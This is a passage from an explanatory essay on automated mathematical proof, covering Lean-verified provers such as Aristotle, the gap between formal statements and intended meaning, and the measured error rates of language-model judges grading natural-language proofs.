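where nₛ and nₛ′ count earlier visits to the two states, and c sets the size of the bonus. Take c = 1, and suppose the search has visited s 100 times. A state with value 0.8 and 80 visits scores 1.04, but a state with value 0.2 and only 5 visits scores 1.08, so the search tries the second one next. If the Critic has undervalued the right path, the search will usually return to it, though perhaps not before the budget is spent. Lean still decides whether to accept the proof.

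Harmonic's prover Aristotle also tries to prove each goal's negation, and success shows that the goal cannot be proved. According to *Aristotle* (2025), it learned its value estimates from goals it had proved and nearby goals it had disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. Some of the goals it failed to prove may be true but difficult, so the model could learn to undervalue goals that need more work. Even so, Aristotle produced machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, using a model with over 200 billion parameters for its search and a separate program for geometry.

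Results on contest problems have since improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

The limits of these systems are clearer in research mathematics. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that wrote complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper also reports that Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. The theorems follow from Lean's axioms, so Aristotle's failure was incompleteness in practice. In *h1* (2026), every attempt at one Erdős problem ran into Lean's time limits. Like the derived prover's ⊥, a timeout does not show that a statement is false.

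### What the checker cannot settle

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Someone who wants to know whether every integer has a smaller one might write (∀x)(∃m) m < x and accidentally let the variables range over the natural numbers. A prover could then disprove the statement, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though every integer does have a smaller one.

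For this reason, Harmonic's researchers translated the 2025 IMO problems into Lean by hand. People also make mistakes when they write formal statements, and researchers cannot rely on the checker to catch them. In a Lean version of a textbook by Terence Tao, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) used a language model to look for errors in the human-written formal statements of standard benchmarks, and sampled 100 that the model had flagged as possibly incorrect.

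Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how Aristotle produced a Lean proof from an informal argument by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. When Kevin Barreto announced the proof on 4 January 2026, the problem's statement on the Erdős problems website was vague, and Erdős's intent was unclear. Aristotle produced another proof two days later, after a further response from GPT-5.2 Pro. The write-up treats the problem as fully resolved, a conclusion that depends on people agreeing about what the question was.

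A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Erdős problem 397, another that GPT-5.2 Pro solved, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO. The same source describes problem 728 as open but minor, and says that it was solved with known methods.

Finally, a proof must be complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, so Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the proof has no such gaps and uses no unsound axioms.

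### Proofs that a model judges

Many systems write proofs in ordinary language, so they don't need a formal statement, but no kernel can check the result. At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 with proofs of this kind. Former medallists graded the OpenAI model's proofs, while Gemini's score was officially certified. Expert graders are scarce and slow, so developers increasingly use language models as judges.

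The verdict is then a graded belief. A judge reads the proof and scores it, and the proof passes if the score is high enough. This is a threshold prover without even the constraints of a Hintikka tree, since nothing guarantees that the judge's scores for related claims are consistent with each other.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) compared such judges with human experts on university-level proofs, counting a score of at least 0.9 as a pass. The strictest judge, DeepSeek-V3, had a false-positive rate of 39.6% and a false-negative rate of 12.3%. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. If that share of a batch were correct, and the two rates are the shares of incorrect proofs passed and correct proofs failed, about 18% of the proofs the judge passed would be wrong. *QEDBENCH* also cites measurements from 2025 in which judges recognized more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid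 ones.

Judges do better with more help. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking scheme along with each proof to be judged. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, requiring all three models to agree gave a precision of 0.855, so human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. A majority vote accepted more proofs, including 91.2% of those the human graders had passed. Requiring unanimity, like raising a threshold, reduces false acceptances but rejects more correct proofs. For an open problem, there is no known correct proof to give the judges.

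Judges can also be used to find solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an F1 score of 0.90 on this task, measured against human experts. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are faulty with the share of faulty solutions that the judge flags, and a perfect judge scores 1.

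These error rates are measured against human grades, which can themselves be wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs with human grades, the graders marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. But they could decline to grade a proof they found too complex, so this figure may not apply to the hardest proofs.

Adding judges is less effective than drawing more numbers in a primality test, because judges trained on similar text are likely to miss the same gaps. If three judges each passed 39.6% of incorrect proofs and their errors were independent, all three would pass only about 6% of incorrect proofs. Shared errors would raise that rate, and no theorem bounds them the way Rabin's theorem bounds the errors of the Miller–Rabin test.

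The gaps can be subtle. While working on an IMO problem, Aristotle wrote an informal argument that confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, calling both "decreasing". A reader could easily miss the error because the surrounding argument was sensible. When Aristotle translated the argument into Lean, it had to specify the kind of sequence at each step, and it corrected the error in the process.
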